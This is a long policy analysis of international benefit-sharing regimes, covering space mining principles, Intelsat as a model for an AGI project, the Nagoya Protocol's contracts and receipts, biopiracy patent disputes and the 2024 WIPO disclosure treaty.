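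The treaty's wording seems to favor allowing extraction, at least of small amounts, but that doesn't settle whether miners must share the gains. A company can own what it extracts and still owe a royalty, as oil companies do in many countries. The fishing comparison tends to hide this, because crews on the high seas traditionally owed other countries nothing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* predicts that developing countries will press for a sharing arrangement if space mining goes ahead.

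### The UN's draft principles

A COPUOS working group on space resources is due to finish a set of recommended principles in 2027. The General Assembly may then adopt them as a resolution. The group's mandate, published in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, mentions benefit-sharing only as a possible subject for further work.

In *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, Freeland and Ahmed (2025), the group's chair and vice-chair, divided the July 2025 draft into two parts. The first covers subjects on which members broadly agree, although many words are still in brackets. It repeats the treaty's language about benefiting all countries and asks states to share scientific data from their mining and, as far as practicable, to restore mined areas to their original condition.

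The second part contains provisions that lack general support. These include the statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation, temporary safety zones around mining sites, and a list of subjects for later work. Rules for "equitable sharing among States" appear only on that list, along with an international licensing mechanism and a proposal to give states and scientists a portion of what miners extract. Neither side has yet got its main demand into the agreed part. One member has proposed an international body to check that mining benefits all states, while another wants the text to state that the principles are not legally binding.

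Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the extraction clause was still among the disputed provisions in October 2025. The chairs published another update that December. In April 2026 they agreed to circulate a consolidated draft by early September, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The working group planned up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September.

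### What countries received in practice

Satellite data are probably the most widely shared benefit of space. The United States has given away images from its Landsat satellites since 2008, the European Union does the same with its Sentinel satellites, and anyone with a receiver can use the civilian GPS signal. A ministry with no space budget can use the images to monitor crops or floods. Serving another user adds almost nothing to the cost of a satellite already in orbit. But the owners share the data by choice and could start charging again. UN principles from 1986 entitle a country only to buy images of its own territory on reasonable terms.

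Orbital positions are scarcer. A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, and satellites placed too close together interfere with each other's signals. Developing countries feared that early users would fill the best positions. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the parts of the orbit above them as national territory, and Colombia repeated this claim in its 2024 declaration on the Moon Agreement. Other governments did not accept these claims. In 1988, members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, adopted a plan that reserves a position and frequencies for each country's national satellite service, even if the country has no satellite. This right is much more definite than anything in Article I, but it is worth little to a government that cannot pay for a satellite.

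### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organisation that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone. It chose a joint project to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned system would mainly have served rich countries.

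Members contributed capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. If the system needed $100 million, a country with a 2 percent share would contribute $2 million and receive 2 percent of the votes and returns. Members also got free access to inventions and technical data. They could win contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies were competitive on price and quality.

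Shares depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States therefore began with about 60 percent of the votes. The first agreement was temporary, and the United States accepted that a later one would reduce its power.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | COMSAT, a private American company set up by Congress | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
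| American votes | About 60 percent at first, never below 50.5 percent | At most 40 percent |
| Other members' influence | Important decisions needed a further 12.5 percent of the votes | An assembly with one vote per country, alongside bodies with weighted votes |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

The 12.5 percent rule meant that the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them permanently.

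Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Poorer countries benefited mainly from the design of the service. Geostationary satellites needed cheaper ground stations than AT&T's proposed system, and Intelsat could not charge poor countries more than rich ones. When competition later forced prices down in rich countries, prices fell everywhere.

Intelsat paid returns according to how much each member had invested, so the largest went to the United States. It never had a fund for countries that could not afford to join. The United States had also kept developing countries out of the founding talks because it expected them to demand equal votes. The arrangement worked well as long as its most powerful members wanted the service themselves. Rich countries lost interest as they acquired regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and Intelsat became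 a private company in 2001.

### Forethought's proposal for AI

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. A few allied countries would start quickly under an interim agreement. The United States would have the most votes but would need some allied support for important decisions. Other countries could join later, with more limited access to the technology.

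Forethought does not argue that such a project is definitely desirable, and it acknowledges several differences from satellites. AGI would matter more militarily, which makes governments less willing to share it. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, particularly for advanced chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. This gives the allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, but it could slow the talks.

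Private control of AI may be the biggest obstacle. In the early 1960s the American government controlled the only Western rockets able to launch communications satellites, so AT&T needed its help to build a system. AI companies already own their models and most of the computing power, so a government would have to buy them out, compel them or offer terms they preferred to going alone.

The proposal also leaves benefit-sharing for later work. Forethought argues that the gains could be large enough to require sharing with non-members, but does not say how much they should receive or who would decide. Its follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, includes draft treaty text and favours a project with a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI. Intelsat's prices fell partly because competitors appeared. A monopoly would not face competition, so countries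 outside the project would need guaranteed prices or payments written into the founding agreement.

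## Sharing through contracts under the Nagoya Protocol

The Nagoya Protocol leaves payment to separate contracts between providers and users, whereas Intelsat's members agreed on one set of rules for prices and returns. Governments have reported receiving a little over $50 million since the Protocol took effect in 2014. About two-thirds of this went to India, where recent payments look more like a tax on seed companies than the result of bargaining.

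### One plant from collection to payment

Suppose a German cosmetics company wants to study a shrub in Cameroon, hoping to find an ingredient for a skin cream. The first three steps follow Cameroon's rules, as described in the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), the main official evaluation of the Protocol.

1. The company asks Cameroon's government for prior informed consent, explaining what it wants to collect and why. The consent lasts one year and allows the company to negotiate with whoever provides the shrub.
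2. The company and the provider sign a contract, known as mutually agreed terms. Suppose they copy the terms of one Ethiopian agreement, which are $50,000 at the start, $2,000 a year for a licence and 3.5 percent of net profits.
3. With the consent and the contract, the company can get a permit.
4. Cameroon publishes the permit on the ABS Clearing-House, the Protocol's official website. This makes it an internationally recognised certificate of compliance, as Plant Success' *Certificate of Compliance with the Nagoya Protocol* (2022) explains. One real example, the ABS Clearing-House's *ABSCH-IRCC-IN-240678-1* (2018), covers commercial access to plants from five Indian states for three years.
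5. Before selling the cream, the company declares to a German authority, which serves as a checkpoint, that it obtained the shrub legally. The authority can then post a notice on the Clearing-House, where Cameroon can see how the company used its shrub.
6. If the cream makes a net profit of $1 million a year, the company owes $35,000 in royalties plus the $2,000 fee.

### Who has to comply

The Protocol binds governments, which then have to pass laws that bind companies and researchers. It covers research and development on the genetic or biochemical make-up of biological material, such as searching orange peel for a new antibiotic, but not importing oranges to sell as fruit.

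National sovereignty allows a government to require consent but does not oblige it to. Of the members that answered the question in their national reports, 74 require consent in at least some cases and 21 do not. Several exempt non-commercial research, and France's exemptions include species that laboratories commonly use.

EU Regulation 511/2014 is the best-known law that applies where the material is used. It requires users to exercise "due diligence" to establish that they obtained their material legally and that they share the benefits on agreed terms. Users must obtain the certificate or equivalent documents, keep them for 20 years after the research ends, and pass the relevant information to the next recipient of the material. If the documents leave doubts, users must get a permit or stop using the material. Researchers make a due diligence declaration when they receive funding for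 such work, and companies make one at the final stage of developing a product.

Compliance with the regulation depends mainly on how carefully the user checked. The regulation does not require European governments to collect royalties for Cameroon, so if the company understates its profits, the provider has to enforce the contract itself.

Enforcement has been light. The CBD Secretariat reports that Germany has fined two users and let others supply missing documents later. Germany dropped some cases because officials in the provider country never replied to its questions. Britain has sent 12 advisory letters. Most governments with laws enforcing the protocol report no violations, but this is weak evidence of compliance, since the checkpoints of only 33 members have received any information from users.

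The United States has joined neither the Protocol nor the Convention on Biological Diversity. An American company still needs Cameroon's permission to collect there, and the provider can sue if the company breaks its contract. But the company won't have to show the certificate at any American checkpoint. The EU's duty applies to research done in the EU, so a company that does all its research in Boston and only sells the cream in Europe would generally escape it. Providers therefore depend mostly on their contracts when the user is American.

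### What Merck promised and what INBio received

The most famous of these contracts predates the Convention. In September 1991 the National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private non-profit organisation in Costa Rica, agreed to supply the American drug company Merck with chemical extracts from wild plants, insects and microorganisms. Merck promised a research budget of $1.14 million over two years, royalties on any resulting products, and technical help and training, according to Utne Reader's *Pharmaceutical Giant Shares the Wealth*. Lesser and Krattiger record that the partners renewed the deal in 1994, 1996 and 1998.

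INBio's co-founder, Rodrigo Gámez, later published what the institute had received. Gámez, in *The Link Between Biodiversity and Sustainable Development*, covers more than 20 agreements signed between 1991 and 2002, including Merck's:

- Research budgets came to nearly $10.8 million.
- Over $600,000 of this went to the environment ministry for conservation. The ministry's share was normally 10 percent, but academic partners did not have to pay it.
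- Milestone payments, which fall due when a potential product passes a set stage of development, came to about $600,000. INBio and the ministry split them equally.
- Royalties, which they would also have split, came to nothing.

These are INBio's own figures, and they do not show how much Merck paid. INBio spent the research budgets on the work its partners wanted, so they were not profit. But they paid for Costa Rican scientists and laboratories, and Gámez considered the resulting skills at least as valuable as the money. Those skills also helped the country write its biodiversity law.

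Gámez thought it was too early to expect royalties, since a product can take 5 to 20 years to develop. That was reasonable at the time, but more than 20 years later Costa Rica's government reported that its drug contracts of the 1990s had brought no significant benefits. Third World Network, a critic of the model, says it promised small fees at the start and larger royalties later, but only the small fees were paid.

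INBio ran short of money. Donations began to fall in 2005, and the institute eventually had to hand its collection of 3.5 million specimens to the state, according to Scientific American's *A Major Center of Biodiversity Research Crumbles*. Contract work had made up only 11 to 17 percent of INBio's budget, so it was not the main cause of the shortfall, but it could not replace the lost donations either. Electricity alone for the collection cost $300,000 a year, half the total milestone payments Gámez reported.

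Costa Rica has since turned to cosmetics, herbal medicines and food supplements, which reach the market sooner than drugs. It reports $5.3 million in benefits over about seven years, so contracts can bring in some money when products are quick to develop.

### Counting certificates

The Clearing-House held 146 certificates from 12 countries in February 2018 and 6,269 from 34 countries in March 2026. Most members have therefore never issued one. Later that March, India had issued 3,561 of 6,311 certificates and France 964, according to News On AIR (2026), part of India's state broadcaster. Spain had issued 320, Argentina 257 and Panama 156, Indian Masterminds reported. Together, these five countries had issued 83 percent of the total.

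The number of certificates is a poor measure of how much access countries grant. Members told the CBD Secretariat that they had issued about 24,253 permits, nearly four times the number of certificates, and 41 members had not yet published all their permits. Some of those permits would not qualify as certificates, because they were ordinary export permits or had no benefit-sharing terms.

Certificates also cover applicants other than foreign collectors. The ABS Clearing-House's *ABSCH-IRCC-IN-247913-1* (2019) records India's approval for an applicant seeking an Indian patent on a herbal treatment for plant pests. India's lead may therefore reflect thorough administration at home as much as foreign demand for its plants. Because most permits worldwide are for non-commercial research, a rising number of certificates does not mean payments are rising.

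### Counting the money

In 2026 governments published their first full national reports under the Protocol. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026) added up the payments in 103 reports and found a total of about $54 million. Only 22 of the 65 countries with access laws reported receiving any money. Van Vooren and Gevrenova are lawyers at Covington & Burling, which advises companies on access rules.

| Country | Reported receipts | Years covered | Share of total |
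|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | 8 | 65% |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | 7 | 10% |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | 8 | 9% |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | 7 | 4% |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | 25 | 4% |
| 17 other countries | $4.6 million | varies | 9% |

The total is about $6 million a year, or less than $100,000 for each country with an access law. The Secretariat's estimate, $53 million, is almost the same, but the two figures are not independent because both rely on what governments reported.

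The reports leave out some payments. South Korea withholds its figures to protect companies' trade secrets, and South Africa excludes money that companies pay directly to people who harvest plants. Many governments have no system for tracking payments. Others gave different amounts in different reports, so the Secretariat used the midpoint between its highest and lowest estimates. The true total could be well above $54 million, but the missing payments would have to be enormous for benefit-sharing to be a major source of income for most countries.

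India's National Biodiversity Authority reported receiving 96.8 million rupees (about $1 million) between April and September 2026, about three-quarters of it from the seed industry, according to The Indian Awaaz's *NBA receives ₹9.68 crore under benefit-sharing framework in six months* (2026). Since 2008 the authority has collected about 2.78 billion rupees and paid out more than 2 billion.

Some of these payments hardly reflect a bargain between a user and a provider. The seed company Advanta paid 29.4 million rupees for material used in 24 vegetable hybrids. The material came from a company Advanta had bought, and officials could not trace it to particular farmers or places, according to IANS's *Biodiversity Authority gives Rs 2.82 crore to States under benefit-sharing mechanism* (2026). The authority therefore divided nearly all the money among state and territorial biodiversity bodies.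 It did much the same with payments from seed companies that had obtained okra, cucumber and watermelon through markets and traders, according to IANS's *Biodiversity Authority disburses Rs 5.68 crore to states under benefit-sharing mechanism* (2026).

India's regulations also set standard rates for commercial use, so the authority does not have to negotiate every payment from scratch. A seed company that breeds and sells in India cannot easily avoid the charge by going to another country. Both probably help explain why India collects so much more than countries that wait for foreign companies to seek access to their plants.

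Brazil also shows that receipts can overstate how much money reaches conservation. The administrator of its benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 running it between 2020 and May 2025, which Van Vooren and Gevrenova put at 16 percent of Brazil's reported receipts. The comparison is rough because the costs cover about five years and the receipts about 25. However, the figure also excludes the cost of the officials who review applications and enforce the law.

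### Benefits other than money

According to the CBD Secretariat, 59 members report having received non-monetary benefits, and 28 report having received money. The most common non-monetary benefits are research results, joint publications and training. Malawian researchers, for example, learned genomic analysis in laboratories at home and abroad, and foreign partners helped to fund their doctorates.

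Ethiopia reports only $71,022 in monetary benefits, but counting only royalties would miss most of the value of one of its deals. It reports that a project using a local sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity that gives one village a round-the-clock water supply.

It is unclear how many of these benefits depend on the Protocol, because scientists were training foreign colleagues and publishing with them long before it existed. Costa Rica does have specific figures, having received 99 final research reports and 33 scientific publications since 2020.

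### What permission costs

Large life sciences companies spend several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year complying with access laws, according to Van Vooren and Gevrenova, and a few spend more than $10 million. If 20 companies each spent $300,000, their total would equal what all the reporting countries receive.

The estimate comes from the lawyers' experience with clients, not from a survey. Their firm earns fees from this work, and Van Vooren represents industry on the committee overseeing a proposed alternative. The exact range deserves some caution, but high costs are plausible when more than 100 countries have their own laws. Cameroon issues a consent, a contract and then a permit, while Malta puts everything in one contract. Only 30 members have published their procedures on the Clearing-House, so a company often has to find out the rules locally.

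Researchers without legal departments may find this even harder. Laird, Wynberg and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink the expansion of access and benefit sharing*, report that negotiations can take years, and that even simplified procedures for non-commercial research took substantial time and money in countries with unclear rules. They cite a 2018 article in *Science* by the entomologist K. D. Prathapan and four others, co-signed by 172 people from 35 countries. Wynberg and Laird (2022), in *Access and Benefit Sharing and Biodiversity Conservation*, also conclude that unwieldy access laws have harmed the research that conservation depends on.

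The long list of signatories shows that the complaint is widespread, but it does not show how many projects failed or how long a typical permit takes. Permit totals do not show this either, because they leave out applicants who gave up and researchers who chose another country. To help measure the problem, a government could publish its waiting times and the number of withdrawn applications.

The system also burdens provider governments. An official may need to understand biodiversity law, genetics, biotechnology and contracts to judge a single application, and many agencies lack staff with this knowledge or lose them soon after training them. Members reported training 342,307 people, or about 14 for every permit issued worldwide. Three-quarters of those trained were in India.

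### Why separate bargaining brings in so little

The parties have to bargain before anyone knows what a sample is worth. Suppose one sample in 10,000 leads to a drug, and the provider then receives royalties of $5 million a year for ten years. The average sample would earn the provider $5,000. If a contract for one sample costs $30,000 in lawyers' and officials' time, the two sides spend six times what the provider can expect to receive.

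But neither side knows the odds, and a provider may fear giving away the one sample in 10,000. Lesser and Krattiger think this fear is a main reason there are so few deals. They argue that hopes of a blockbuster drug can prevent agreement on samples for industrial uses that would earn much less. Peru, for instance, asks for 15 percent of net sales for the use of traditional knowledge. Its government reports that users found the rate too high, which may be why users have struggled to reach agreements.

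A provider could ask for more money upfront, but the user would then carry the risk that the sample is worthless, and so would pay only a modest sum. Upfront payments still seem to be the usual outcome. The CBD Secretariat found that 22 members had received access fees or other initial payments for genetic resources, while 12 had received milestone payments, royalties or licence fees.

Competition between countries that share a species further weakens a provider's bargaining position. A user put off by one country's terms can also try one of the 21 members that do not require consent, or work from gene sequence data instead. A provider can therefore lose the user by asking for a higher royalty, but a lower one may not cover the cost of running the system.

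### Whether to extend the model

In 2020, several UN bodies were applying access and benefit-sharing to other subjects, including influenza viruses and marine life on the high seas. Laird and colleagues supported its aims but argued that year against extending it unchanged. They thought that almost 30 years and tens of millions of dollars spent on designing policies had produced little conservation, technology transfer or money.

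Their main objection was that contracts over physical samples no longer suit the way scientists work. Researchers combine material and data from many places, and often cannot say which sample produced a result. Delays are especially dangerous with pathogens. Concerns about complying with the Protocol had reportedly delayed influenza samples sent between laboratories in Southeast Asia and South America, and between France and Switzerland.

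The CBD Secretariat offers the most developed defence of the Protocol. It attributes the low receipts to the system's youth and expects payments to spread as countries gain experience. Many members are still writing their laws or setting up the offices to apply them, and a product can take decades to reach the market. The Secretariat also points to non-monetary benefits, and 73 members say the Protocol has contributed to conservation in their country. Those 73 responses are weak evidence, because governments were assessing themselves and more than half answered only "to some extent".

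The argument about time is better, but the older systems only partly support it. Brazil has earned an average of about $80,000 a year over 25 years. Costa Rica earns more than most countries, but it achieved this by moving away from the drug contracts that were supposed to produce the large royalties. Experience seems to help countries choose better customers and simplify their procedures, but most samples are still worth less than the cost of negotiating over them.

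Defenders of the Protocol have a stronger reply on fairness, because a provider that can refuse access has at least some power to demand training or a share in the research. Van Vooren and Gevrenova criticize the Protocol's finances but credit it with establishing that genetic resources are part of a country's natural heritage. Laird and colleagues accept that exempting gene sequences would leave a huge loophole.

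Laird and colleagues suggest separating access from payment. Researchers could use sequence data freely, and taxes or levies paid into a common fund would provide the benefits. If the fund is meant for conservation, industries that destroy biodiversity, such as mining and logging, should also contribute. Separating access from payment would spare a botanist the negotiation and remove the need to trace each product to one plant. But a provider would give up its right to refuse access to the data, and Laird and colleagues concede that such funds have a poor record of raising money.

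## Detecting use without permission, from biopiracy cases to patent disclosure

A provider can enforce a Nagoya contract, or demand one, only if it knows that someone has used its plant. Most research happens in laboratories, where providers can't see it. Patents are the main exception, because an inventor has to publish a description of the invention to get one, and anyone can search the records for a familiar plant. If a company keeps its method secret instead, there is no patent record to search.

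Critics call unauthorised use of this kind biopiracy. The Canadian campaigner Pat Mooney coined the word in the early 1990s, according to *The 2024 WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources* (Xu, 2026). Mooney meant the taking of genetic resources and traditional knowledge from Indigenous peoples and local communities through patents and similar rights. The word still has no agreed definition, and people use it for different things, including a company ignoring a consent law and a patent on a remedy that people already knew. The company may owe the provider money, while the patent is invalid and the usual response is to get it cancelled.

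### Cancelling the turmeric and neem patents

In March 1995 the US patent office granted two scientists a patent on healing wounds with turmeric powder, either swallowed or put on the wound. Indians had long used turmeric to heal wounds. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, a state body, challenged the patent in October 1996. The patent office rejected all six claims on 13 August 1997, according to the council's statement in Rediff's *Why CSIR won the battle of Haldi*. The inventors had tried to save the patent by limiting it to surgical wounds that would not heal, but the examiner found that obvious too.

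Under American law at the time, the use of a remedy abroad did not count against a patent unless someone had described it in print. India could win because its medical literature covered turmeric. A community that passed on its remedies by word of mouth would have had a much weaker case.

The dispute over the neem patent took ten years. Neem is a tree native to the Indian subcontinent, where farmers use its seeds against pests. In 1990, the American company W.R. Grace and the US government applied for a European patent on controlling plant fungi with neem oil, which they received in September 1994. Three opponents challenged it in June 1995: Magda Aelvoet, a Green member of the European Parliament; the Indian campaigner Vandana Shiva, on behalf of a research foundation; and an international federation of organic farming groups. Bullard, who represented the federation, writes in *Freeing the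 Free Tree* (2005) that the opponents considered the patent a theft of knowledge that Indians had used for centuries.

The European Patent Office revoked the patent after a hearing in May 2000, but on narrower grounds. Abhay Phadke, an Indian agronomist with a neem product of his own, testified that he had tested a similar oil with farmers in western India in 1985 and 1986, so the method was not new when Grace applied. The owners appealed and lost on 8 March 2005. According to the European Patent Office's *T 0416/01* (2005), the appeal failed because the method was obvious from a 1981 scientific paper reporting that neem oil inhibited a mildew that attacks peas. The appeal board did not decide whether the opponents had proved Phadke's trials.

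A businessman's field trials and a journal article decided the case, rather than centuries of practice. Campaigners celebrated it as a victory for traditional knowledge, and the patent office did accept in 2000 that such knowledge can defeat a patent. Even so, anyone planning a similar challenge should probably look for dated documents first.

Cancelling patents one at a time is also slow. Bullard counted 65 neem applications at the European Patent Office by 2005, of which 22 had succeeded. The opponents had removed one of those 22, with a law professor's help and donors' money, and the ruling had no direct effect outside Europe. In the turmeric case, India Environment Portal's *Unfounded euphoria* noted that another 11 patents were still pending in the United States.

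Neither victory brought in any money. Revoking a patent ends the owner's monopoly, so any company can then use the method without paying the former owner or the people who discovered it. Revocation also may not undo the harm that campaigners complain of. Bullard writes that Grace's purchases of neem seed in India had pushed the price above what poor people could afford, but the company did not need a European patent to buy seed.

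### What the San received for hoodia

The San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, traditionally ate hoodia, a succulent desert plant, to suppress hunger on long hunts. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research patented P57, an appetite suppressant from the plant, and licensed it to the British company Phytopharm. San representatives began to seek a share in June 2001, the month a British newspaper reported on the project.

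The San and the research council signed an agreement in March 2003. It entitled the San to 8 percent of the milestone payments and 6 percent of the royalties that the council received from its licensee, according to *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, a case study by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and similar rights.

These percentages applied only to what reached the research council. If the council received 5 percent of sales, for instance, the San would get 6 percent of that, or 0.3 percent of sales. On sales of $100 million a year, they would get $300,000. Public Eye's *The SAN CSIR ABS Agreement*, a critique by a Swiss campaign group, estimated the San's share at between 0.03 and 1.2 percent of net sales. It also objected that the San could not claim joint ownership of the patent or challenge it. That condition made some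 commercial sense, since the San's income now depended on the patent surviving.

The San expected milestone payments of 8 million to 12 million rand over four years, according to SouthAfrica.info's *Indigenous plant benefits San*. The first payment was 259,000 rand, or about $35,000, and later payments left the total far below the forecast. Pfizer, the first large company to work on the hoodia drug, hoped for a billion-dollar market but gave up its rights in 2003. Unilever then tried to develop hoodia as a diet food and dropped it in 2008, after tests raised doubts about its safety and effectiveness. The San received no royalties from a licensed product because none reached the market.

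### Why the rooibos levy paid

Rooibos, a South African plant used for herbal tea, was already a profitable business when two Indigenous peoples, the San and the Khoi, asked for a share. Under South African law, companies needed a benefit-sharing agreement to get a permit. The industry negotiated because it feared losing its licence to operate, according to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*.

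The agreement, reached in March 2019, covers the whole industry. Processors pay an annual levy of 1.5 percent of the farm-gate price, which is what they pay farmers for the harvested tea. If a processor pays 40 rand for a kilogram, the levy is 60 cents, whatever the tea later sells for in shops. The money goes through a government trust fund to the two peoples' organisations.

The South African Government reported that ten processors paid just over 12.2 million rand in the first year's levy. The payment was worth roughly $700,000 in July 2022, when Engineering News covered it in *South African rooibos tea industry pays out to indigenous people*. Later levies have probably not added a large sum, since the $4.6 million that South Africa has reported covers all its benefit-sharing agreements.

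Even so, one year of rooibos levies matched the most that the San had expected from four years of hoodia milestone payments. The rate was lower, but it applied to about 813 million rand of existing purchases. To get the same sum from their 6 percent share of hoodia royalties, the San would have needed the research council to collect about 203 million rand. If the council received 5 percent of sales, hoodia products, which did not yet exist, would have had to sell around 4 billion rand a year.

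The levy also avoided most of the detection problem. Nobody had to prove which tea depended on whose knowledge, because every processor paid on all the rooibos it bought. An official could check ten companies' purchase records. The companies could not easily move elsewhere, since rooibos is grown commercially in only one region of South Africa.

A levy doesn't guarantee that the money reaches everyone with a fair claim. Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives argue in *SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough* (2025) that small growers still gain too little from the trade. Processors might also recover some of the cost by paying farmers less. A levy suits established products that pass through a few companies the government can regulate. It would not have helped much with neem oil, which foreign companies could make from seeds grown on several continents.

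### India's digital library

Because of the turmeric case, India began preparing its evidence in advance. Down To Earth's *Patenting a tradition* (November 1997) reported government plans to catalogue the medicinal uses of plants in old Indian literature. The result was the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library, which Xu describes as a database of more than 34 million pages in several languages. A patent examiner who cannot read Sanskrit can use it to check whether a supposedly new remedy appears in an old medical text.

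India also uses the library to oppose patent applications before they are granted. In one case about turmeric, it supplied passages from several traditional medical books on treating inflammation and other conditions, according to TKDL's *Pre-Grant Opposition under Section 25.(1) of Indian Patent Act 1970*. Opposing an application is much cheaper than ten years of litigation over a granted patent.

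The library is good at preventing bad patents but does little to bring in payment, because evidence that a remedy is old and public also shows that nobody can claim a monopoly on it. India gives up very little by cataloguing knowledge that has been in print for centuries. But a community that documents an unpublished remedy could lose its main bargaining advantage, which is that outsiders do not know the remedy. The legal scholar Peter Yu compares inviting communities to document such material to "asking them to dig their own grave". Some communities also regard documentation as incompatible with their own laws and customs.

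### What the 2024 WIPO treaty requires

Governments can require patent applicants to disclose where their material came from, rather than leaving providers to search for suspicious patents. Colombia proposed such a rule at WIPO in 1999. After 25 years of talks, WIPO's members adopted the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge on 24 May 2024.

The duty to disclose applies when an invention is "based on" a genetic resource or on traditional knowledge associated with one. Under the text published by WIPO (2024), this means that the resource or knowledge must have been necessary for the invention, and that the invention must depend on the resource's specific properties or on the knowledge. A neem fungicide would meet both conditions because it works through the properties of neem oil, but a new crop sprayer that engineers happened to test on neem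 trees would not.

An applicant whose invention meets the test must then provide the following:

- For a genetic resource, the country of origin. If the resource comes from several countries, the applicant names the one that actually supplied it.
- If the applicant doesn't know the country, the source of the material, such as a gene bank or research centre.
- For traditional knowledge, the Indigenous people or local community that provided it. If the applicant does not know who that was, a source such as a scientific article is enough.
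- If the applicant knows none of this, a declaration to that effect.

The applicant does not have to show that the provider consented or agreed to terms. Disclosure gives the provider a lead, but the provider must still find out whether anyone owes it money.

The older cases suggest that lead might be more useful in some cases than in others. Grace's neem patent described an extraction that used seeds from Africa, where people have planted the tree widely. Under the treaty, Grace might have named only an African country, unless it accepted that its invention depended on Indian knowledge. Disclosure could have done more for the San, who might have learned about the hoodia patent from the application instead of the press. But if the researchers had learned of the plant's use from a book and did not know which community had provided the knowledge, they could have named the book instead.

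### The limits on sanctions

The treaty lets governments penalise applicants who fail to disclose, but they must first give applicants a chance to correct the omission, except in cases of fraud. Governments may not revoke a patent or make it unenforceable solely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless there was fraudulent intent. They also may not require patent offices to check whether a disclosure is true.

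Xu argues that these limits discourage applicants from asking where their material came from. The treaty does not require them to make a reasonable effort to trace it, and it is hard to prove that someone who claims ignorance meant to deceive. Xu would require evidence of a proper search, set a deadline for corrections, and make applicants prove that they had no fraudulent intent.

The limits were a compromise. Japan, South Korea and the United States warned that harsh penalties could stifle innovation, while African and Latin American governments and Indigenous representatives argued that weak penalties would not stop biopiracy. Infojustice reports that delegates accepted milder remedies so that applicants would disclose with less fear of punishment for mistakes.

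Revocation would have been an awkward penalty anyway, because it ends the patent income that a provider might want to share. It is useful mainly as a threat that gives the patent owner a reason to negotiate. A fine paid to the provider might work better, but the treaty does not create one.

Some countries may have to weaken their laws if they join the treaty. India can revoke a patent if the applicant omits or misstates the origin of biological material, and Uganda, Samoa and Namibia have similar rules. India has not signed the treaty. Uganda has ratified it, and because the treaty does not allow reservations, Uganda would probably have to limit revocation for non-disclosure to cases of fraud once the treaty takes effect.

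### Experience with national disclosure rules

More than 30 countries already have their own disclosure rules, according to Xu, but the rules vary widely. China and Switzerland apply theirs only to patents, while Brazil and Ethiopia extend them to other intellectual property. Some European countries' rules cover genetic resources but not traditional knowledge. Some laws cover only material from the country's own territory, so they don't help foreign providers. Penalties range from none to fines and revocation.

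The main objection to disclosure is that it creates uncertainty for patent holders. The United States argued at the World Trade Organization that plant material passes through so many hands in global trade that its origin can be hard to trace. A company might spend years developing a drug and then lose its patent because a supplier named the wrong country of origin. Critics add that tracing material raises costs and delays research.

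Supporters reply that patent applicants already have to describe their inventions in detail, and that naming a source usually costs less than correcting a patent granted by mistake. Xu cites research from Brazil suggesting that disclosure can improve legal certainty and encourage companies to work with communities. This support is modest, since the finding is only that disclosure "may" have this effect, and Xu gives no figures for new partnerships or payments. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare patent filings and benefit-sharing contracts before and after a country introduced a disclosure rule.

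The uncertainty objection is stronger against India's law than against the treaty. Under the treaty, an honest applicant can correct a mistake, or declare that the origin is unknown, without risking the patent. The drawback is that careless applicants get the same protection.

### Ratification and the patent-filing system

The treaty needs 15 parties to enter into force and had four by late July 2026, according to *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) by ABS Canada, a Canadian research project. Malawi joined in December 2024, Uganda in July 2025, Albania in March 2026 and Peru on 8 July 2026. At that pace the fifteenth would join in 2032. It could happen sooner, as ABS Canada heard unofficially that several other governments were preparing to join. In *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*, Wendland calls for a core group of countries to speed up ratification and defend the treaty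 from its opponents.

WIPO (2026) listed 44 signatories in March, including Australia and Switzerland but not the United States, China, Japan, South Korea or the European Union. The treaty could still reveal some use by companies from non-signatories. An American firm seeking a patent in Peru would have to disclose its source, and Peru would have to make the information available under its patent procedures.

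Many companies, however, file through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets them seek protection in many countries with one application. Xu argues that this older treaty prevents governments from adding a disclosure requirement to such applications. That may overstate the problem, since members such as China and India have disclosure rules. The 2024 treaty calls for members of the older treaty to consider changing its filing rules to make disclosure easier. At WIPO's meetings in July, the United States led the opposition to even exploring a change.

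### Inventions made from gene sequences

The treaty does not mention digital sequence information, the gene sequences that researchers download from databases. Because the treaty defines genetic resources as material, a government could decide that an invention made entirely from downloaded data falls outside the duty to disclose.

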